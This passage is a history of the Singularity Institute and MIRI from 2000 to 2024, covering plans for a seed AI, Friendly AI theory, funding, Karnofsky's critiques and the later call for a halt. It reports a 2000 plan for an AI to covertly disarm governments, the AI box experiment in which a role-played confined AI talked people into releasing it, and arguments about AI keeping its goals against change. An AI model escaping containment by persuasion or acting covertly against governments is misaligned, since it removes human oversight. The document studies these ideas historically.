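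The plan for the next few days relied on a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Yudkowsky guessed that a superintelligence could use this equipment to develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days. Assemblers would then spread quietly around the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The AI would reveal itself only after that. Drexler had wanted an alliance of democracies to be the leading force, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a handful of programmers to start up a machine that would disarm every government without asking them. He added that he was not a nanotechnology expert and "could be totally off base".

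He also had a fallback in case nanotechnology came first. He wanted people to design self-sufficient space stations in advance, so that part of humanity could survive a war, and to design a seed AI for the extremely fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The brute force of those computers might make up for the AI's lack of intelligence.

### Who would decide and who would pay

Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" for the institute was that its board of directors would lose their nerve when the seed AI was almost ready to run. The staff would inform the board, whose members would turn out to be donors who thought the Singularity sounded cool but never got used to the idea that it might happen. They would call a halt or demand something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Yudkowsky considered unworkable. When Yudkowsky asked who should decide how to program the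 AI, his first answer was "Well, me, of course." His more general answer was that whoever knew the most about it should decide.

He did not want the Singularitarians or the whole planet to vote on it either. He wrote that the deep policy questions "are, ultimately, engineering questions", and that if people treated them as political, every government and television commentator would have a claim to interfere.

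He trusted the engineers because he thought someone who understood the AI intimately would be unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal. This argument addresses recklessness but not honest mistakes, and an engineer who is wrong about how the AI will behave may be completely confident. An engineer could also understand how a goal system works without knowing which goals to give it.

The plan included one check on the institute. The code would be open, so the staff could leave with it and start again elsewhere. Yudkowsky wanted to publish the accounts, and even everyone's salary, partly to make this easier. But this would protect the engineers from the board while giving everyone else little more than the chance to read the code.

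Yudkowsky expected many people to react badly to the project and hoped to finish it before the Singularity became a public issue. He planned to leave the most shocking parts out of introductory articles, but ruled out lying. If governments restricted AI, the project could move to Australia or China, or go underground. He had already given up the idea of running the seed AI across the internet, mainly because it would have been too easy a target for protests and regulation.

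He chose a charity over a company because he thought investors would insist on keeping the code private. The project would then have ten paid programmers, when it could have had one and a thousand volunteers. He also doubted that investors would accept profit as a side effect of ending the human condition. He hoped that rich people in Silicon Valley would pay instead. (The institute itself was in the Atlanta area until 2005.) His best guess was that it needed about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He also estimated roughly what the institute could do with different amounts of money:

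| Money | What Yudkowsky expected it to pay for |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | The legal work for a charity with no other income or spending |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time programmers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| About $10 million | Whole development teams, paid writers and perhaps a small start on the seed AI |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | The whole route to the Singularity, possibly in time to beat nanotechnological war |

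The sum that might have been enough to meet the deadline was far larger than $300,000. Yudkowsky was counting on volunteers and a new industry to make up most of the difference.

### Why a private team replaced the open-source project

The open-source plan lasted about eight months. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky declared large parts of it obsolete on 1 September 2000. In a note at the top of the document, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not currently intend to use open-source methods, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now expected.

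Yudkowsky had come to think that a seed AI would take far fewer resources. Between January and September he had rewritten *Coding a Transhuman AI*, rushing out a first release in May for the Foresight gathering. In a mailing-list message of January 2001, he wrote that he had once imagined the whole human race linking up its computers to build the AI, but had now "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers.

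He had also reduced his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. He reasoned that brain cells work at only about 200 steps per second, which is too slow for a calculation with thousands of steps in a row. The brain therefore has to use a huge number of cells at once to get the same result in very few steps. A fast processor can do the steps one after another, with much less total computation.

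His earlier estimate was 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he expected to be available in 2025. A cut of three or four orders of magnitude would reduce it to 10¹⁴ or 10¹³. If computers double in speed every two years, a thousandfold cut brings the date forward by ten doublings, or twenty years, to about 2005.

Yudkowsky was relying heavily on an informal argument. It works for tasks that are naturally a sequence of steps, but vision, for example, seems to involve a lot of work that really is parallel. He did not show how much of the brain's activity was of each kind. Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, asked for a write-up, some evidence and a staffing plan. Yudkowsky replied that he had only said he *thought* he knew how to do it. He had not produced an architecture, found the money or hired anyone. He suggested that if she liked the theory about the brain, she could write it up for a journal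 herself.

He told her that the institute would first get tax-exempt status, then make the design detailed enough for engineers to work from, then find the money and the engineers, and then start. Yudkowsky (2001) reported the tax-exempt status on 8 April 2001 in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*. A longer announcement, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, says that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to build the seed AI "which becomes the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence", and that it was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

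The change had a drawback that Yudkowsky does not discuss in his note. Under the open-source plan, companies would have used weaker versions of the AI for years before anyone built the seed AI, and anybody could have examined the code. A private team on a short schedule would have much less experience to draw on and fewer people to catch its mistakes, so it would have to get the AI's goals right mostly by thinking about them in advance.

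### What *Creating Friendly AI* added

In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted the later versions of Aicore to have a safe goal system with nearly all the precautions that a real AI would need, but he spent far more of the plan on programming languages. The next year he wrote almost three hundred pages on the AI's goals. He circulated a draft that spring, and the Foresight Institute passed on his description of it as the first specific proposal for designing a benevolent AI. He released the finished version in June, with endorsements from Drexler and from Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind.

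*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that makes plans in the real world and acts in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. Yudkowsky meant this to include AIs that had improved far beyond the human level. This ruled out methods that relied on the AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would stop working as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force. This left giving the AI good goals and making sure they stayed good.

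Yudkowsky thought a list of rules would not be enough. He imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both parties ultimately want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI with the rule "drive on the left" would keep enforcing it even if the left was more dangerous, but an AI with the aim of preventing accidents could look at the facts and choose the safer side. Similarly, he wanted a Friendly AI to respond to what its programmers intended by their instructions, and ideally to do the friendly thing even if all of them had misunderstood what that was.

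However, the AI can correct its programmers only by some standard, and if the programmers get that standard wrong, it will make the wrong corrections. Yudkowsky considered an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the entire solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone. He pointed out that this example is frightening only because everybody who hears it already knows that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. People make such judgements through complicated mental processes, and an AI that fully understood these processes might not need crude rules.

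He may have been right about that, but an AI could understand what people would object to without caring about it, and it has to do both. Most of the book is about how to design goals that would achieve this. Yudkowsky discussed measures including several layers of error detection, injunctions against certain actions, and a hardware "flight recorder", though nobody had an AI to try them on.

That August, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the order of the institute's work in a message, *Milestones for GISAI*. (GISAI, or *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, was the institute's design document.) The modest early goals were for the parts of the program to work separately, and then to combine to produce a single thought that the programmers had arranged in advance. Later the AI would learn the concept "three billiard balls", then "three", and eventually "number". It might be able to learn tic-tac-toe along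 the way.

Yudkowsky still told the programmers to prepare for a hard takeoff during the first of three stages, while the AI was altering itself without much intelligence, though he thought a takeoff was more likely later, once the AI had something like human intelligence. He knew how to build many abilities that together should be sufficient for a takeoff, but he did not know which of them were necessary, so he could not conclude that the program was safe for now because it lacked one of them. The structure of the Friendliness design had to be complete before the AI rewrote itself in machine code or became very creative about its own design, and preferably much sooner. Not knowing which abilities are necessary for a takeoff is a good reason to start safety work before a machine looks dangerous, whether or not Yudkowsky was right about how to build one.

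In 2002 he also tried to show that containment was unreliable, using a role-playing exercise he called the AI box experiment. He played a confined AI and tried to persuade another person to let it out. Nathan Russell let it out in March and David McFadzean in July, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Two conversations are weak evidence of how persuasive a superintelligence would be. But if a person can sometimes talk his way out, it would be unwise to rely on a guard's resolve to contain something much cleverer.

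In the book's policy chapter, Yudkowsky opposed both regulating AI and giving it up, and favoured selective support. He compared the progress of Friendly AI with that of computing power, unfriendly AI and other technologies. The previous year's plan had only required AI to be developed before nanotechnology, but Friendly AI now also had to be developed before unfriendly AI.

### What happened to Flare

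The institute formally launched the Flare project on 23 July 2001, and Dmitriy Myshkin led it. In the full version of the language, a program, its data and a record of its state at any moment would all be written in XML, a text format that makes it easy to label things. One programmer might label a number as a price in dollars, and another program could use that label without disturbing anything else. Yudkowsky believed that people think in a similar way, by noting all sorts of facts about things, and that an AI could more easily understand and improve its own code if it could attach notes to that code.

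Flare had lost much of its purpose before the project began. In the original plan, it would bring the institute volunteers, credibility and an early success while the much harder work on AI was getting started. A private team needed these less. In August 2001, Yudkowsky still called the language "necessary", but only as a more powerful programming tool, and he stressed that the AI's milestones had nothing to do with it.

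The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* attributes this to technical challenges and shifting priorities, but gives little detail. Yudkowsky had decided only a few months earlier that he was not ready to start writing an AI, so there was no urgent need for a better language to write it in. The timing suggests this was another reason for the cancellation.

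### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated this decision to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, had they worked, they would have killed everyone. He had grown up loving technology and had thought of the future as indestructible. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, he believed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would happen and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". He had assumed that an AI that was intelligent enough would turn out well more or less by itself, but he now concluded that it would not.

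The change was gradual. By 2001 he had accepted that someone had to design Friendliness, and had written a book about how to do it. But he later recalled that he did not believe emotionally that the attempt could fail, much as a teenager may know about car accidents and still not wear a seat belt. In late 2002 the possibility of failure became real to him, and he saw that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". He found this very difficult. People in the field respected those who had code, or were at least ready to write some, but had no respected role for someone who intended to build an AI and was still working out how.

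This undermined his case for speed, which had treated the Singularity as a single good outcome. Suppose that a hurried project has a 70% chance of finishing before a nanotechnological war and a careful one has a 50% chance. Suppose also that the hurried AI has a 20% chance of being Friendly and the careful one a 60% chance. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

| Project | Finishes in time | AI is Friendly | Good outcome, if every superintelligence is good | Good outcome, if only a Friendly one is |
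|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 70% | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Careful | 50% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Hurrying is better in the first case and worse in the second, although the danger from nanotechnology is the same in both. Yudkowsky's view was more extreme than this example, because he thought his early designs had practically no chance of being Friendly. Finishing them earlier would only have brought disaster sooner.

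Yudkowsky explained this with the example of a landmine. Clever arguments for stepping on ground that might be mined don't change whether a mine is there. He decided that he should not go ahead until he knew positively that the ground was safe. Having the best project in the field would not help, because projects were not being graded "on a curve".

Readers of the essay soon asked what would happen if somebody else went ahead. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in the comments that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness before building anything would probably not be first, and its work would then be unlikely to affect anything. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible. He also suspected that people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important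 things.

Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness could not be added to a finished AI because it ruled out many designs from the start, so building an AI and making it Friendly were one problem. He also said he could not see what the problem required while watching his rivals and the clock. This is a good explanation of why a hurried team might fail, but it does not give a careful team any way to stop a hurried one.

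The disagreement depends largely on whether safety comes in degrees. If some extra precautions make a disaster somewhat less likely, Legg's approach is sensible and it is worth trying to be the team that takes them. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought that an AI whose design was even slightly wrong would not be safe at all. In that case, a project with some precautions is hardly better than one with none, and there is no point in winning the race with it. Neither man had much evidence about how precise the design would need to be.

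Yudkowsky still felt short of time. In December 2002, in a passage quoted by one of the commenters, he said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but he thought it would need at least $100 million a year, which nobody was offering. Meanwhile, he said, "Moore's Law goes on ticking". Computers were becoming cheaper and more powerful every year, which presumably made it easier for someone careless to build an AI.

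He wrote the essay six years after the event, in a series about how he had learned to think better, so it may make the change look more sudden than it was. The institute changed more slowly, and its official purpose was still to create a self-improving AI. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still looking for bright programmers and planning a book on rationality that might attract some. A year later the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004) carried an appeal for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, all of it for a "subsistence salary" so that he could keep working on the theory of Friendly AI. The first donor had pledged $2,000.

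## The Singularity Institute after 2004: from building AI to research, and then to calling for a halt

Tyler Emerson became the Singularity Institute's first executive director in March 2004. His job was to build a community that could pay for the development of Friendly AI. The existing community gave too little for this. The institute's May bulletin listed $8,600 in one-time gifts for March and April, including $7,000 from one man, and five regular donors who together gave $280 a month.

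The institute still intended to write the AI itself, and announced in the same bulletin that it would produce the world's first AGI, a Friendly seed AI. It said that finding developers was a top priority, as the team had only two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. But its policy was not to start any project that might threaten human existence until it had proof that the result would be good for all of humanity. Such proof is hard to get for any large program, so the institute was recruiting for a project that its own policy did not yet allow it to start. Over the next twenty years it gave up on building an AI, then on most of its research into how anyone could build one safely, and eventually campaigned for everyone to stop trying to build one.

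### Thiel, the Summits and LessWrong

In February 2005 the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to the rich technologists Yudkowsky had hoped would fund the project. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, one of them, the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, matched donations of up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006, and joined the institute's board of advisers that February. A full match would have brought in $200,000, ten times the most that the 2004 appeal for Yudkowsky's salary could have raised. Thiel kept donating for years, and he also invested in DeepMind, a company trying to build general AI.

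The institute held its first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford University, in May 2006, and ran one every year until 2012. By 2011 the Summit drew about 1,000 people, according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). The Summit made a small profit, and the institute also valued it as a way to meet people. Some speakers, including David Chalmers, later did research that the institute considered important. Chalmers identified the premise missing from Good's argument.

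Yudkowsky looked for researchers less directly. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well, and in February 2009 he set up LessWrong, a community blog on the same subjects. He also wrote a Harry Potter story whose hero thinks like a scientist. The institute hoped that people who enjoyed this material would become interested in Friendly AI, and that a few would be good enough at mathematics to work on it. From 2009 it invited some readers to spend several weeks there as visiting fellows.

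This worked fairly well as recruitment. Many of the fellows first found the institute through LessWrong, which had over 100,000 visitors a month by 2011, and at least four of the major donors in 2013 had first heard of it through the Harry Potter story. But it produced research slowly, because the institute's main researcher was spending his time on essays and fiction.

### The finances in 2011

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute in February 2011 and published his notes. They told him that the institute spent about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned $80,000; the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000; the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, about $50,000; and the researcher Anna Salamon, $36,000. The fellows' programme cost about $15,000 a month for room, board and some small stipends. These items add up to about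 $406,000 a year, which left about $94,000 for everything else.

The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. It was still "trying to lay the basic groundwork" for building a Friendly AI, and it estimated that the project could cost several million dollars a year once it had the groundwork and the right team. But it told Karnofsky that it had no immediate plans for more money, though Vassar wanted some for a panel of experts who would evaluate the research on subjects such as nutrition. The panel had nothing to do with AI, but he thought it would show that the institute was good at making sense of evidence.

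Karnofsky suggested a more direct test. If the institute understood intelligence unusually well, it should be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software, which would bring in money and impress outsiders. The institute replied that general knowledge about how to build AGI could be dangerous, because its mission was to ensure that someone built Friendly AI before anyone built unfriendly AI. In 2000, Yudkowsky had planned to fund the seed AI by giving companies a weaker version of it, but by 2011 the institute was reluctant to release even a by-product.

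This was a reasonable policy if the institute had dangerous knowledge. But an institute with no special knowledge could say the same thing, and donors could not tell the difference.

### From building an AI to planting the seeds of research

The institute had already begun to describe its role more modestly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that the institute was too small to do all the necessary research but could "get the ball rolling". They wanted others to work on Friendly AI, on copying human brains safely, on models of how AI might develop, and on better ways for institutions to handle risk.

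They also explained what a theory of Friendly AI might prove. Nobody can tell by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but they might be able to tell that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Similarly, researchers might be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, but not that it would succeed.

The guarantee would have to be very strong. An AI can usually learn from a bad plan and try again, but if it damages its own goals, it may not want to repair them. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI making a million successive changes to its own code. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, the chance of its goals surviving all of them would be about 37%. They therefore wanted mathematical proof and did not trust testing alone.

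Yudkowsky and his colleagues did argue that an AI's goals would tend to survive when it rewrote itself. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI that can correctly predict the effects of rewriting itself should likewise refuse changes that would give it different goals. But an AI with bad goals would keep them for the same reason, which makes it even more important to get the first version right. They accepted this, and thought the hard part was choosing a mind that already preferred to be Friendly. They thought people's values were too complicated to write down, and suggested that the AI might work out what people would ask for if they knew more and thought faster.

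The institute briefly considered restricting AI by treaty. It doubted that anyone could enforce a strict treaty, because AI offered such large benefits and gave its owners such an advantage over their competitors. It reversed this position fourteen years later.

The Singularity Institute's strategic plan of August 2011 set out the same approach as a list of tasks. Its three core strategies were to solve research problems in Friendly AI and related fields, attract more people and money, and run the organisation better. The institute planned to look for researchers at universities and at mathematics and programming competitions. With another $500,000 a year, it would hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer course for gifted students, and offer large prizes for solving important problems. Without the extra money, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and then return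 to Friendly AI.

Much of the plan is routine administration. The institute intended to write job descriptions, publish audited accounts and arrange credit to cover salaries when cash was short. It also wanted to hand over its rationality courses to a new organisation, which became the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012.

### Karnofsky's objections to the argument

In May 2011, Karnofsky discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become a donor. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, took part in the first call. In the record that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited, Tallinn put the percentage chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". He thought the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He compared the situation to defusing a bomb, where doing nothing is worse than making an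 imperfect attempt.

Amodei was not sure that there was a bomb, or that it looked anything like what the institute expected. He thought the most likely outcome was that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to what happened. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may not help the bomb squad by thinking up ideas before it arrives.

A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* made three main objections to the institute's case. The first was that an AI with goals the institute believed to be Friendly would still probably lead to disaster. He put the chance above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. The proof might contain a mistake, the goals might have unforeseen consequences, or the AI might have a faulty picture of the world. He quoted Wei Dai, a cryptography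 expert, who had pointed out that such mistakes are common in security proofs. Karnofsky also argued that complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them first, and that this one would allow no test.

His second objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of machine. He used Google Maps as an example. It works out which route is best and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. He divided the way such a program works into two steps:

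1. The program calculates which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the data it has.
2. A *tool* then explains the result to the user, whereas an *agent* carries out the action.

In most existing software, programmers can separate these steps and leave out the agent's version of the second one. Karnofsky expected the same of AGI. A tool would have no wishes of its own and no reason to deceive anyone. People could use it to study Friendliness, and it would probably make all earlier theories on the subject obsolete.

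Third, he thought the institute's scenario relied on a sudden jump to AGI and on too many other specific assumptions. More limited AI might first change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. Friendliness might also come naturally with useful AI, since programmers generally judge how intelligent a program is by whether it does what they want. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

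Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since November 2011, answered Karnofsky point by point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard and listed several more ways it could fail. But he thought that not trying would almost certainly lead to an unfriendly AI, so even a small chance of success was better. So the first objection alone does little to weaken the institute's case. However, Muehlhauser assumed that the default outcome is terrible, which Karnofsky disputed in his third objection. If ordinary development would probably turn out all right, a method with a 90% failure rate is a bad idea.

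In a separate reply, which Muehlhauser summarised, Yudkowsky argued that a tool would pose many of the same hazards as an agent. It would still need an accurate model of the world and of what its user meant, and checking these would take the same experts that the institute was trying to train. He also thought it unfair to blame the institute for not discussing tools, because many people had a solution they considered obvious, and their solutions all differed. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, for example, and Ben Goertzel had criticised the institute for pursuing Friendly AI at all.

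Tallinn had already found another weakness in the idea. With hardly any extra work, someone could make an agent by connecting a tool to a very simple "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and then performs that action. Muehlhauser similarly argued that agents are more powerful than tools, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a competing seventh team could build an agent and destroy the world.

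This is a strong argument against relying on tools, but research on Friendliness does not stop the seventh team either. It helps only if a careful team first builds a Friendly agent powerful enough to stop the others. Muehlhauser did think a Friendly superintelligence could prevent all other existential catastrophes, so his defence depends on a large first-mover advantage. Karnofsky had also argued that a team reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so he thought security measures against such people would be more useful.

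In reply to the third objection, Muehlhauser denied that the institute's case depended on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks and won't necessarily do what people like. Research can improve the odds that they will, and it should start early because it may take a long time. The change could also be abrupt without self-improvement. If computers become powerful enough for AI long before anyone writes the software, there could be ten billion copies of the first AI as soon as people could copy the program.

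This case is much easier to accept than the one Yudkowsky had made in 2000. It is also a weaker reason to fund this particular institute, since many kinds of research might make machines more likely to do what people want. Muehlhauser answered that the institute was not committed to any single theory and wanted to gather experts who could judge, as AI developed, which research was still relevant.

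### Karnofsky's objections to the organisation

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent enough for its mission. It had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and it rarely tested itself in ways that could show it was wrong. Its staff seemed to believe, without much evidence, that they were unusually rational. He suspected that Thiel and Kurzweil supported the Summit, or ambitious technology in general, but did not share the institute's views on Friendliness. He also thought the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or theory.

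He was especially bothered by the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. He concluded that withholding donations would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving.

Muehlhauser had read a draft and told him that most of the complaints were either correct, particularly about past competence, or ones that the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He admitted that the staff had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. He said that two former employees had taken the money and that the institute had won judgments ordering them to repay it, though it had recovered only several thousand dollars. At least three members of staff now checked the accounts regularly. (An intern had uncovered the theft, and the institute made her chief compliance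 officer.)

He defended the institute's use of its time more firmly. He argued that a serious Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. Until very recently the institute had had neither, so it had concentrated on building a movement that might provide both. This explains LessWrong and the Summits well enough, but it also means that after twelve years the institute had not really begun the work it was founded to do.

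### The new name, and how long the institute meant to build the AI

Singularity University announced in December 2012 that it was buying the Summit. The institute then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), probably on 30 January 2013. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives both that date and 2012, but MIRI itself gives 2013. In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would do less outreach and more work on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

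These changes addressed some of Karnofsky's complaints, but he may not have caused them. The institute's 2011 plan had already proposed handing over the rationality courses so that it could focus on research. But the plan also treated the Summit as a growing source of income, so selling it was a change of direction.

There is conflicting evidence about how long the institute still meant to build the AI itself:

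| Date | Source | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Tax forms | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| From May 2007 | Mission statement | Develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI |
| 2010–2012 | Mission statement | Develop the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and support other researchers |
| February 2011 | Interview with Karnofsky | Lay the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI |
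| August 2011 | Strategic plan | Do research, attract people and money, and improve the organisation |
| 2013 | Mission statement | Do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement" an AI with humane and stable goals |

In 2012 Karnofsky still described the institute as trying to build and launch a Friendly AI itself. Muehlhauser's reply was ambiguous on this point. He wrote about the chance of winning by trying to build one, but he described a Friendly AI team as experts who would study risks and designs.

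In its own short history, MIRI dates the important change much earlier. It says that the founders set out to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that the institute turned to making such an AI safe after Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003. This is accurate about what most worried Yudkowsky, but it leaves out the plan to build the AI, which lasted at least another decade in some form. The institute was still recruiting developers for it in 2004. Building the AI seems to have remained a long-term goal until about 2011 and to have been a last resort in 2013. The words "as necessary" suggest that by then the institute would have been content for somebody else to build it safely.

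### Mathematics and large grants

MIRI's research from 2013 grew out of a question the staff had described to Karnofsky in 2011, which was how a machine can keep rewriting its own code and still have the same overall goal. MIRI ran workshops on simplified versions of the problem. One topic was *logical uncertainty*, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that are already true or false but that nobody has had time to work out. Another was *Vingean reflection*, or how an AI can trust a more intelligent successor when it cannot predict exactly what that successor will do. A third was decision theory for machines that have to take predictions of their own behaviour into account.

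The best-known result was *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on reasoning under logical uncertainty. The same year, MIRI published a second research agenda, on machine learning, in which programs learn from data. Most successful AI programs already worked this way. MIRI cut back this work in July 2017, after two of the researchers had left and a third had taken leave. That month, Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, one of its main funders, questioned whether MIRI's more abstract work was the best approach. He suggested that a machine-learning approach, in which systems learn from human behaviour, might be more practical.

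Open Philanthropy still gave it a great deal of money. Karnofsky had co-founded this organisation too, and Muehlhauser left MIRI to work there in 2015. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records these among MIRI's largest gifts:

| Year | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur | $500,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million over three years |
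| 2017 | Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum | $763,970 |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.1 million over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy, with Ben Delo | $7.7 million over two years |
| 2021 | A donor of the cryptocurrency MakerDAO | $15.6 million, of which MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million a year |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4.4 million |

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI four grants totalling about $14 million, including Delo's share. It made the first despite disagreeing with MIRI about technical approaches, so its support is not clear evidence that it thought the mathematics would succeed.

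According to MIRI (2024), the institute spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. This is roughly what it had told Karnofsky a project to build Friendly AI might cost, but by then it no longer thought lack of money was the main obstacle.

### Research in private

In 2017 MIRI's leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They began exploring new approaches that involved more engineering, while continuing the mathematical work. In November 2018 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private unless it had a reason to publish. The policy was meant to limit the harm others might do with the results. The institute had used a similar argument against commercial products in 2011.

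Some work stayed public, including a series of articles by Garrabrant and Abram Demski on *embedded agency*, the study of AI systems that are part of the world they reason about. But most of the new research was secret, so outsiders could no longer judge it. This removed one of the institute's ways of finding out whether it was wrong, and Karnofsky had already complained in 2012 that it had too few.

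Keeping its research private may also have cost MIRI money. Its year-end appeal raised over $2.5 million in 2017, $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. In a later review, MIRI named the private research as one possible reason for the fall, along with lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in when and how people gave. Buterin's gift made up almost a third of the 2017 total, so secrecy was probably not the main cause.

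In December 2020 MIRI reported that some approaches it had started in 2017 were progressing more slowly than it had hoped. It had begun to scale back its research on *alignment*, the later name for the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Its leaders had come to doubt that MIRI or anyone else would solve the problem in time. Much of the work was private, so there is little public evidence of how far these projects got or why they stalled.

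### Calling for a halt

In June 2022 Yudkowsky restated his long-standing fears about AI in an essay called *AGI Ruin*. The following March he reached a far larger audience with an article in *Time*, where he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce advanced AI models. He did not expect governments to adopt the ban, which would allow no exceptions for them or their armies. Under it, countries would shut down the largest computer clusters and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the limit over time as better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computing.

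MIRI made public communication and policy its main work in January 2024. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it did so because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide. MIRI believed, it said, that nothing less would prevent future AI from destroying humanity.

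The institute had argued in 2010 that a strict treaty would be hard to enforce because AI was valuable and gave an advantage to those who had it. Both reasons were at least as strong in 2024, when companies were spending vastly more on AI. MIRI's case for a treaty therefore rests mainly on the fact that it had come to believe there was almost no chance of aligning AI in time, which would make a treaty with a small chance of working the better option. People who are more optimistic about alignment, or who think a failed attempt at a treaty could worsen competition between countries, have less reason to agree.

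The change required different people. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed it but wondered whether staff who had probably joined for their technical knowledge could do policy and outreach. In spring 2024 MIRI set up a team to study how governments could regulate AI in practice. MIRI soon sent comments to the United Nations and two United States government agencies, on subjects such as how the government buys AI and whether developers should release their models for anyone to download. In June 2024 Garrabrant and the rest of the team working on the theory of agents left to continue independently.

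In December 2024, MIRI wrote that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was extremely likely unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier research. It still supported some alignment research, but thought the field as a whole had moved far too slowly. In its current description of itself, MIRI says that stopping all AI development until the alignment problem is solved is "the only reasonable response". On this view, it hardly matters which company or country builds a superintelligence first, because any that built one now would lose control of it.

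MIRI expected to have $16 million at the end of 2024, enough to operate for just over two years. It was hiring people to write for the public and had a forthcoming book. It did not know how many donors to its research on building safe superintelligence would also fund a campaign to prevent superintelligence from being built.

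## Ben Goertzel's and Peter Voss's ventures: building general AI as a business and in the open

Ben Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research for a time, but he did not accept that people should prove a general AI safe before they build it. He thought people would learn how to make AI safe by building early versions and studying how they behaved. He had been trying to build a general AI since 1997, three years before the institute existed, first with investors' money, then with income from consulting, and then in an open-source project.

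### A thinking machine with products to sell

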